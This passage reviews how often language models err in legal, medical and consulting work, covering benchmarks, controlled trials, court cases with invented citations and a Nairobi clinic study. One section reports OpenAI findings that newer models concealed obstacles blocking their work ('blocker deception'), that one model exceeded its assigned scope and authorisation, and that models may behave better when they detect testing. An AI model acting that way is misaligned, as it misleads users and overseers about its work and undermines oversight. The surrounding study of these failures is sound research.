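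The difference was usually higher for answerable questions, so the models contained some information about which questions they could not answer. But it was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and recorded which gates stayed open or closed despite pressure to do the opposite. A median of 5.2% of components mattered. Those that favoured answering were more concentrated in the earlier layers, while those that favoured declining tended to act near the end and were often too weak to reverse the result.

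Moderately amplifying the late components reduced wrongly attempted answers from about 30% to 20%, but it raised needless refusals from 32% to about 42%. A small separate program that read the same components decided correctly whether to answer 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models did, and cut needless refusals to 13%. The models therefore contained useful information that their output did not reflect. The study covers only unanswerable questions, so it does not explain why a model would give the wrong dose of a real drug.

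Parts of a model that predict its hallucinations do not necessarily cause them. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), including some at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, retested an earlier claim that a few "hallucination neurons" both reveal and cause false answers. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, eight of 348,160 units were very good at distinguishing reliably right from reliably wrong answers to biomedical questions. But on general trivia, switching off nine such units lowered accuracy only slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, and switching off random units in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Most of the selected units also behaved much like others that the method had not selected.

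### From a mechanism to an error rate

Tracing a mechanism can show that a structure exists in a model and affects its output, but not how often the model uses it in practice. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from these successes. The Dallas example shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku could combine two facts without writing down the step between them. We can't infer from it how often the model would correctly combine a statute with an exception in a separate regulation.

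Realistic tasks are also harder to trace. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied Qwen2.5-7B as it carried out 300 tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of actions available on the page. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, it chose something not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist. Adjusting the components that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9% of these errors, because the computation was spread over many parts of the model and the relevant information varied from case to case.

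A probe did better, distinguishing upcoming hallucinated actions from valid ones fairly well before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe found corrected 85% of the hallucinated actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the benefit.

The value of such a correction depends on how often the model hallucinates. At the rate in this study, 1,000 actions would include 326 hallucinated ones. The correction would fix about 277 of them and spoil 47 valid actions, a large improvement. If a better model hallucinated only 20 actions in 1,000, a correction with the same success rates would fix 17 and spoil 69. People using the system therefore have to count its errors on their own tasks to know whether the correction would help.

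## Controlled studies of professional work

Researchers can count a model's errors by giving it assignments from a profession and having someone mark the results. On such tests, the best models of 2026 often produce documents that experts like at least as much as a professional's. The models do much worse when a legal report has to cover every issue, or when a client has ordered a 3D model or an animated film. Results also change when a person works with the model, because people catch some of its mistakes, adopt others, and sometimes ignore its correct advice.

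### Legal questions and whole assignments

Legal publishers began selling research tools based on language models in 2023. These tools look up real cases before answering, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a Stanford study, tested such promises with about 200 legal questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

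One answer presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error. The products have changed too much since 2024 for these rates to describe them now.

In newer tests, models must produce a finished piece of work. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. A model reads a folder of documents and produces work such as a report for the team handling a deal. In one task, it looks for clauses that a change in a company's ownership would trigger. The marking scheme has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents, and the model passes only if it meets all 57. According to ClawdBytes (2026), a site that summarises AI news, Harvey considers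 a report that identifies eight of ten risks "materially incomplete", because a missed risk could change the economics of the deal.

Requiring a model to meet every criterion is a severe standard. If a model has the same independent chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, it passes the whole task 5% of the time when that chance is 95%, 18% when it is 97%, and 56% when it is 99%. In Harvey's first results, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) described legal work as "far from saturated" by the leading models. When Artificial Analysis launched its own version of the test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 14.2% of the tasks. It may well have met most of the criteria, but the pass rate doesn't show whether its errors were usually small, such as missing a minor date, or serious, such as missing a clause that would have stopped the deal.

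In the current version, a panel of judges marks the work, and a single material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero. Artificial Analysis found the fewest such hallucinations in GPT-6.2 Astra's work, at 0.03 per task. OpenAI reports that Astra's pass rate was more than double that of Claude Fable 5.2 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*), so Fable 5.2 must have failed more than half of the tasks. Astra's hallucination rate isn't directly comparable with the Stanford rates, because a model given the relevant documents is less likely to invent anything than one answering an open question about the law. But it suggests that a lawyer reviewing such work should now spend more time looking for omissions.

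### Documents, designs and films

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals across the economy. Its 1,320 tasks are based on the work of people with an average of 14 years' experience. They cover 44 occupations, including compliance officers, social workers and film editors, and typically require a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks two unlabelled files, one from a model and one from a professional. In October 2025 the best models were approaching the professionals' standard. In later results, the top model won or tied about 74% of the comparisons.

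The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects were worth over $140,000 in total and took more than 6,000 hours of work. The average project therefore cost about $580 and took a professional about 25 hours. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a paying client would consider it at least as good.

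When the test came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the result in July and gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the current best rate may well be higher.

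Some of the failures looked like successes at first. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that the picture did not show. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs that hold the stone were carelessly made. A client who judged by the pictures would have made the mistake that Bender and her co-authors expected from readers of fluent text.

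An automated judge made this mistake too. The researchers built it from a leading model and tuned it until its average for four older systems matched the human evaluators'. It then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, more than twice the human figure, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To catch the false bathroom picture, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and today's models are still weak at operating such software. Checking a legal report against a list is easier, but an automated judge that was accurate for last year's models may still overrate this year's.

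The newest scores on GDPval's tasks also come from a panel of judges. In the version described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the panel compares models' files in pairs on 220 tasks and calculates chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The three are practically level, because the margins of error are about 26 points and, under the usual chess formula, a nine-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons. The panel compares the models only with each other, so the ratings don't measure how often any of them would beat a professional.

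The difference between 74% on GDPval and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index probably comes mostly from the kind of work, since models write reports better than they operate design software. The length of a job explains little of it, because models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. Models can finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours, but they cannot yet transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

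Both tests also leave out part of a professional's job. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not show that a model could do a whole occupation. For example, a client who asks a solicitor for a will may not mention a child from a first marriage, and the solicitor has to know to ask.

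### Medical answers

In medicine, OpenAI's HealthBench Professional gives models the kinds of questions that clinicians ask, and marks each answer against a list of criteria. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also had doctors answer every question. The doctors were specialists in the relevant field, with web access and as much time as they wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists the scores:

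| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

A score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by including 3.5 times the natural share of the most difficult conversations, and doctors trying to trip up the models wrote about a third of the examples. The doctors' low score is also hard to interpret, because a specialist answering a colleague may lose marks for leaving out a point that seems obvious to both.

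OpenAI wrote the test, sells the winning product, and used GPT-5.4 to mark the answers. It took some precautions, including deducting marks for length, since longer answers might otherwise score higher just by mentioning more. Blind marking of the same answers by independent doctors would better test whether the product beats specialists. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that language models are useless for clinical questions because they don't understand medicine.

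The main comparisons average eight answers to each question. This gives a steadier estimate of a model's typical performance, but it can hide a bad answer that a doctor who asks only once could get. For example, if seven answers score 65 and the eighth scores 17, the average is 59.

### Rare severe errors

Win rates have a similar weakness because they count every loss equally, whether a memo has a clumsy layout or overlooks the deadline for an appeal. Suppose a model and a lawyer each write 100 memos, and experts prefer the model's 80 times. If three of the model's memos would lose the client's case and one of the lawyer's would, the model does three times as much serious harm despite its higher win rate.

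Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate a sample of GPT-5's failures on GDPval. The experts rated about 27% as bad and about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a patient the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 fell short of the professional on about 61% of tasks, so roughly one in 60 of all its files was catastrophic. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. To know whether GPT-5 fails catastrophically more often than professionals do, researchers would need to rate the professionals' failures in the same way.

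Most tests are also too small to detect rare but severe errors. If 220 files contain no severe errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a firm producing 10,000 documents a year would send out 140 with a severe error. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 files with no severe errors, and someone would have to check each file carefully enough to notice one. An expert choosing the better of two reports may miss such an error because they may not look up every reference.

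### Reliability over repeated runs

A model can also get a task right once and wrong the next time, because software draws its tokens partly at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how severe the consequences are when it does. In tests of 14 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

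If a model gets a task right 95% of the time, and its runs are independent, the chance of five correct runs in a row is 0.95⁵, or 77%. But runs of the same task are often not independent, because a model may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. Two models can both be right 95% of the time on average and differ in this respect:

| Chance of being right | Errors strike any task at random | Errors always hit the same 5% of tasks |
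|---|---|---|
| One task, one run | 95% | 95% |
| One task, all of five runs | 77% | 95% |
| Five different tasks, one run each | 77% | 77% |
| One task, majority of three runs | 99% | 95% |

A consistency check, like the one Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA, catches most random errors. It does not catch the fixed 5%, so the user has to find out which tasks the model cannot do. A firm that specialises in one of those tasks could get a wrong answer every time from a model with excellent average accuracy.

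Real models show both kinds of error. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues used a benchmark called *τ-bench* to test GPT-4o as a customer service agent for a simulated online shop. It completed about 61% of the tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% of them eight times out of eight. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of tasks. GPT-4o could therefore do some tasks dependably, but one success at a task did not guarantee that the next attempt would succeed. The scores are now out of date, but developers can run the same test on any new model.

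An unreliable system is less dangerous if it reports its own failures. In two tests in November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The newer models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

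For a professional, an omission of this kind can be worse than an obvious failure. Suppose an assistant has to summarise twelve witness statements and can't open one of them. If it reports this, someone finds the file. If it summarises the other eleven and presents the job as finished, the summary contains nothing false, but the solicitor goes to court without knowing that a witness is missing.

OpenAI sometimes holds back a model because of its conduct. Riley reports that it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay sufficiently within its assigned scope and authorisation. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests of conduct to become more misleading over time. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would look more reliable in the laboratory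 than in an office.

### Law students with AI tools

In most offices a person reads the model's work before using it, so the quality of the reviewed work matters more than the model's own score. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) predicted that fluent text would lead people to check too little. Trials can test this by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 law students six assignments, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. The students worked without AI, with o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that retrieves real sources. Both tools improved the quality of their work. In five of the six assignments, they also raised productivity, measured as marks per minute, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent. Much of the 140% gain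 came from working faster.

Students using o1-preview also handed in some invented material. This supports the 2021 warning, since they had the chance to check the material and missed the errors. Hallucinations were about as common in the work of students using Vincent as in the work of students who used no AI. Both tools produced fluent text, so the number of errors that survived depended partly on which tool students used.

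An earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but barely improved the quality of their work. The gains in quality therefore seem to have come with better models, and they should carry over to current ones, which are much stronger than o1-preview. The rate of invented material will probably differ. Practising lawyers may not benefit as much as students, because they already know more and a real case lasts longer than an assignment.

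### Members of the public with a medical question

The largest gap between a model and its users appeared in an Oxford trial of 1,298 adults in Britain, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each participant a scenario written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models. The rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

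When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the people without a model did.

The conversations show that this happened partly because participants often left out important symptoms. The models also typically suggested more than one condition, and participants did not know which to believe, so some gave a wrong final answer even after a model had mentioned the right one. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of a brain bleed, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was told to get emergency care.

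This is weak evidence that fluency misleads, because many participants failed to adopt correct advice, but it is much stronger evidence against judging a medical chatbot by its exam results. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, and the simulated results did not predict how people would do. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could easily miss the problems people have when using it.

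It is uncertain whether the result holds for current models. A newer model may ask better questions, which would bring out symptoms that people leave out, and may give more consistent advice. But someone who doesn't realise that a stiff neck matters may still not mention it. Only a new trial with real people can show how much of the gap remains.

### Doctors with good and bad advice

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' scores on difficult written cases, even though doctors know which symptoms matter, which should help them get more out of a model. Half of the 50 American doctors in the trial could use GPT-4. They scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it had access to better answers than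 the ones they gave, as did the participants in the Oxford trial.

Qazi and colleagues found a much larger benefit in a trial in Pakistan. They first gave doctors 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who then had GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those with only ordinary resources. The training may explain why these doctors gained so much more than the Americans, but the two trials also used different models and doctors with different backgrounds.

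The same research group tested automation bias directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 AI-trained doctors six written cases, with advice from GPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. Half of the doctors received correct advice on every case. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% with correct advice and 73% with the partly wrong advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower.

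This is good evidence that wrong advice affects doctors even after they have been trained to evaluate a model's output. However, part of the difference may be due to the loss of good advice. The trial had no group working without a model, so it cannot show how many of the errors the doctors would have made on their own. It also does not isolate the effect of fluency, since the same mistakes might have misled them just as often in a clumsy note or from a senior colleague.

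Doctors may well accept wrong advice from current models too, because this tendency concerns people more than software. The harm depends on how often a model is wrong, and a current model would probably be wrong far less often than three times in six on cases like these. Rarer errors might do less damage, or they might be harder to catch because doctors stop looking for them, which would fit Bender's warning about systems that are right 95% of the time. To find out, researchers would have to vary the error rate and count how many mistakes doctors accept.

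In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues report a 2026 trial in which nine general cardiologists used the records of 107 real patients to assess them for suspected inherited heart disease, with or without AMIE, a medical system from Google. Specialists who compared the assessments preferred those made with AMIE in 47% of cases and those made without it in 33%, with the rest tied. They found clinically significant errors in 13% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24% of those made without it.

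That count is a better measure of patients' safety than the preferences are. AMIE's help nearly halved the share of assessments with a significant error, but about one in eight still had one. The benefit should extend to newer models if the doctors using them can judge the advice as well as these cardiologists could. Unlike the members of the public in the Oxford trial, the cardiologists already knew the general field and needed help only with a specialised part of it.

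A doctor's review of a model's answer may also become less useful as models improve. In OpenAI's original HealthBench study, doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A model graded those answers too. The average score would also barely change if a doctor left 99 answers alone and removed a dangerous dose from the hundredth.

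### Learning a skill with a model's help

A reviewer has to know the subject to catch such an error, and relying on a model may make the subject harder to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them access to an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished only a couple of minutes faster, a difference that was not statistically significant.

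Not everyone who used the assistant learned less, and developers who asked it to explain things tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. The trial lasted about an hour and involved a single library, so it cannot show what happens over a career. A stronger model would probably save more time, making it more tempting to hand over the whole task. Junior lawyers and doctors have traditionally learned to spot errors by doing routine work, which is also the work their employers are most likely to give to a model.

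## Errors and results recorded in courts, firms and clinics

Records of real use include much that controlled trials leave out, such as tight deadlines and colleagues who assume that somebody else has checked. Invented citations have got past lawyers, prosecutors and at least one judge, although courts seem to have reported fewer new cases as 2026 went on. Clinicians in Nairobi made better decisions when a model checked their notes, but researchers have not been able to show that patients recovered more often.

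### Invented cases in court

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023). Roberto Mata sued an airline over an injury, and his New York lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

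Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025 to find out whether they were really a problem in law. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

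Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Most of the lawyers' entries don't identify the software. ChatGPT appears most often in the 117 that do, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers.

Penalties are usually modest. Courts ordered a payment in 158 of the 587 cases involving lawyers, and the median payment was $3,000. Professional sanctions followed in 116 cases, and some entries record only a warning. Langham (2026), who counted all American entries, found monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases from 2025 (19%) and 58 of 668 from the first part of 2026 (9%). Judges may have become more lenient, or they may not yet have decided on penalties in many of the newer cases.

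Charlotin distinguishes between invented cases, false quotations and real cases that a filing misrepresents. Anyone with a legal database can find an invented case in a minute and a false quotation by searching the text of the judgment. Finding a misrepresented case requires reading and understanding it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which one side pointed out invented quotations in the other's brief. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI without checking the citations and the next day filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. An Oregon court called a similar correction a cover-up, and that case led to the largest payment by a lawyer in the American data, $110,204.

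### Whether the problem is growing

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Vaquill's counts of American cases involving lawyers support this, rising from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. But lawyers were also using AI much more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Also, Charlotin did not start looking for cases until 2025, so he probably missed more of the early ones.

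If lawyers file four times as many AI-assisted documents and the share with invented citations halves, the number of documents with invented citations still doubles. Calculating an error rate requires the total number of AI-assisted documents filed, including those in which nobody found anything wrong, and no court records this. Three hundred documents with invented citations would be 0.3% of 100,000 AI-assisted documents but 0.03% of a million.

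The count has recently started to fall. According to Robert, Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered", even though he offers reference-checking software and would benefit if lawyers worried more.

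If use is still growing, fewer cases would mean that the error rate is falling even faster than the case count. However, the latest figures will rise as Charlotin finds older decisions. He added 150 cases between 10 October and late November but had only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those he added date from before October. A decision may also come months after the filing it concerns. And judges who have seen many fake citations may stop writing about each one, which would lower the count even if filings had not improved.

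The database also includes only errors that somebody noticed. It is easy to prove that a cited case was invented, so courts catch these errors and describe them. A lawyer may lose a case by adopting a weak argument that a model suggested, without anyone tracing the loss to the software. The database's growth is therefore poor evidence of how often AI leads to bad legal advice.

### How false citations reached a judge's order

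Individual cases are better evidence of how errors get through. Hannah Payne is serving life plus 13 years in Georgia for murder and other crimes. When she asked for a new trial, an assistant district attorney used AI software to draft briefs opposing the request and an order for the judge to sign. The prosecutor did not check whether the cases the software cited existed or supported her points.

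The district attorney's name was also on the briefs, but nobody in her office stopped them. The draft order then went to the trial judge. According to Law & Crime, the draft was 37 pages long and the final order was 33, so somebody presumably edited it. Yet the order the judge signed in September 2025 still contained the false citations, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. The prosecutor then cited more cases wrongly in her appeal brief.

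The state's highest court finally caught the errors. At a hearing in March 2026, the chief justice asked the prosecutor how the false citations had got into the order. She said she did not believe they had been in her draft. After the court demanded a written explanation, she admitted using AI and not checking its citations. The court had listed nine bad citations in the order. She identified twelve more in her earlier briefs and withdrew nine from her brief on appeal.

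In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Georgia Supreme Court suspended a lawyer in the case from practising before it for six months. It also cancelled the trial judge's order and told the judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had drafted. The justices did not rule on Payne's appeal, so almost eight months after the first order she was still waiting for a valid decision on her request.

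Several people nominally reviewed the software's output before it became part of a signed order. If three people each checked independently and each missed one false citation in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But a judge who assumes that the prosecutor has looked up the cases isn't making an independent check. When everyone relies on the person before them, three signatures offer no more protection than one. Trials with a single user cannot detect this form of automation bias, because the judge was trusting a colleague and may not have known that software was involved.

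### The English courts

The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Frederick Ayinde had challenged a London council for not housing him while it reviewed a decision about his case. His barrister cited a judgment, *El Gendi*, that supposedly condemned another council for the same failure. That judgment does not exist, and the reference number given for it belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" councils to provide this housing, but the Act uses the word "may". Looking up *El Gendi* would have exposed the false citation but not the misstatement of the Act, which could have mattered more to Ayinde's claim.

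An earlier ruling in the same case had found five fictitious citations, as New Law Journal reported in *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). Ayinde's solicitors called them "cosmetic errors", and the judge could not establish whether AI had produced them. Lawyers could invent cases before chatbots existed, and the High Court mentions a barrister who went to prison for 12 months after deliberately causing another person to put a fake authority before a court.

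In June 2025 the High Court considered Ayinde's case together with another involving false citations. It decided not to start contempt proceedings against the lawyers, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), but warned that a public reprimand alone would rarely be enough in future. It also said that free tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". The judges based this assessment on guidance and past failures, not a measured error rate. It was reasonable in 2025, but assistants have since become better at finding and reading real cases.

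Cases continued after the warning. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) reports that a British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. In November the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report, adds that the case apparently came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. A lawyer can therefore pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot.

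### A consultant's report

The best-known failure in consulting came to light because one reader happened to know the subject. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on its welfare system that it had paid Deloitte A$440,000 (about US$290,000) to write. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. He alerted the media (Newsday, 2025).

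Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a senior official asked Deloitte to respond to the allegations by the end of the day. In another email, the department asked Deloitte to check every reference and citation and wanted a "personal assurance" that the corrected report would be accurate. Deloitte issued a new version, admitted using an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service, and agreed to a partial refund (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Willison (2025), in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*, quotes a note in the new version about corrected errors in the citations and reference list.

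Deloitte also stated that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Even if true, this is not very reassuring, because either the invented papers were cited for show or the findings had lost some of their support. Fortune (2025) reported in November that another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, contained fabricated research.

Consulting has fewer safeguards than litigation. A lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to look up every case cited, and courts publish their decisions. Nobody has the job of finding errors in a consultant's report, and many reports stay private. So the two known cases in consulting don't show that consultants make this mistake less often than lawyers.

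### A safety check in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In early 2025 Penda tested AI Consult, a program that sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o at several points in a visit. It shows a green mark if the model finds no problem and a yellow one if the model has a suggestion. Serious concerns trigger a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician makes the final decision.

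Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied about 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to an AI decision support tool. For the others, the model ran in the background without showing its warnings. A panel of 108 doctors then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and marked significant errors, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

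| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the main period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Based on these figures, the share of visits in which the doctors found a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

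Clinicians initially ignored many of the warnings, and the first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians, had respected colleagues promote the tool, and told each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The model did not change, so much of the benefit seems to have depended on how Penda managed its staff.

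Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of them were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients. Staff filed 12 safety reports, and reviewers found no case in which the model's advice had caused harm. Two patients died after visits in which the model had raised red warnings. One patient's clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the warnings. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had access to the tool but may never have seen the warnings, which did not yet display reliably.

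OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, selected the doctors who rated the visits, and cites the results in its publicity. Random assignment and blind rating make it harder for a sponsor to influence the outcome. However, the doctors judged only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in how they treated patients.

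### The later trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the same tool again with a stricter measure. They counted treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days. The trial involved 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it, and researchers from the Kenya Medical Research Institute led it, though some Penda staff were co-authors.

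Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports only the adjusted decrease and says it was not statistically significant. The plausible range for the adjusted odds runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not show whether the tool prevents treatment failures.

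The tool may still have had an effect. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had the tool. But about 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure with or without it, so there was little room for improvement. One of the researchers told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients, roughly 15 times as many as the trial had.

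The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red warnings. It rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of the warnings, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in just 28% of cases. Clinicians often failed to use good advice, as did doctors in the trials that gave them access to GPT-4.

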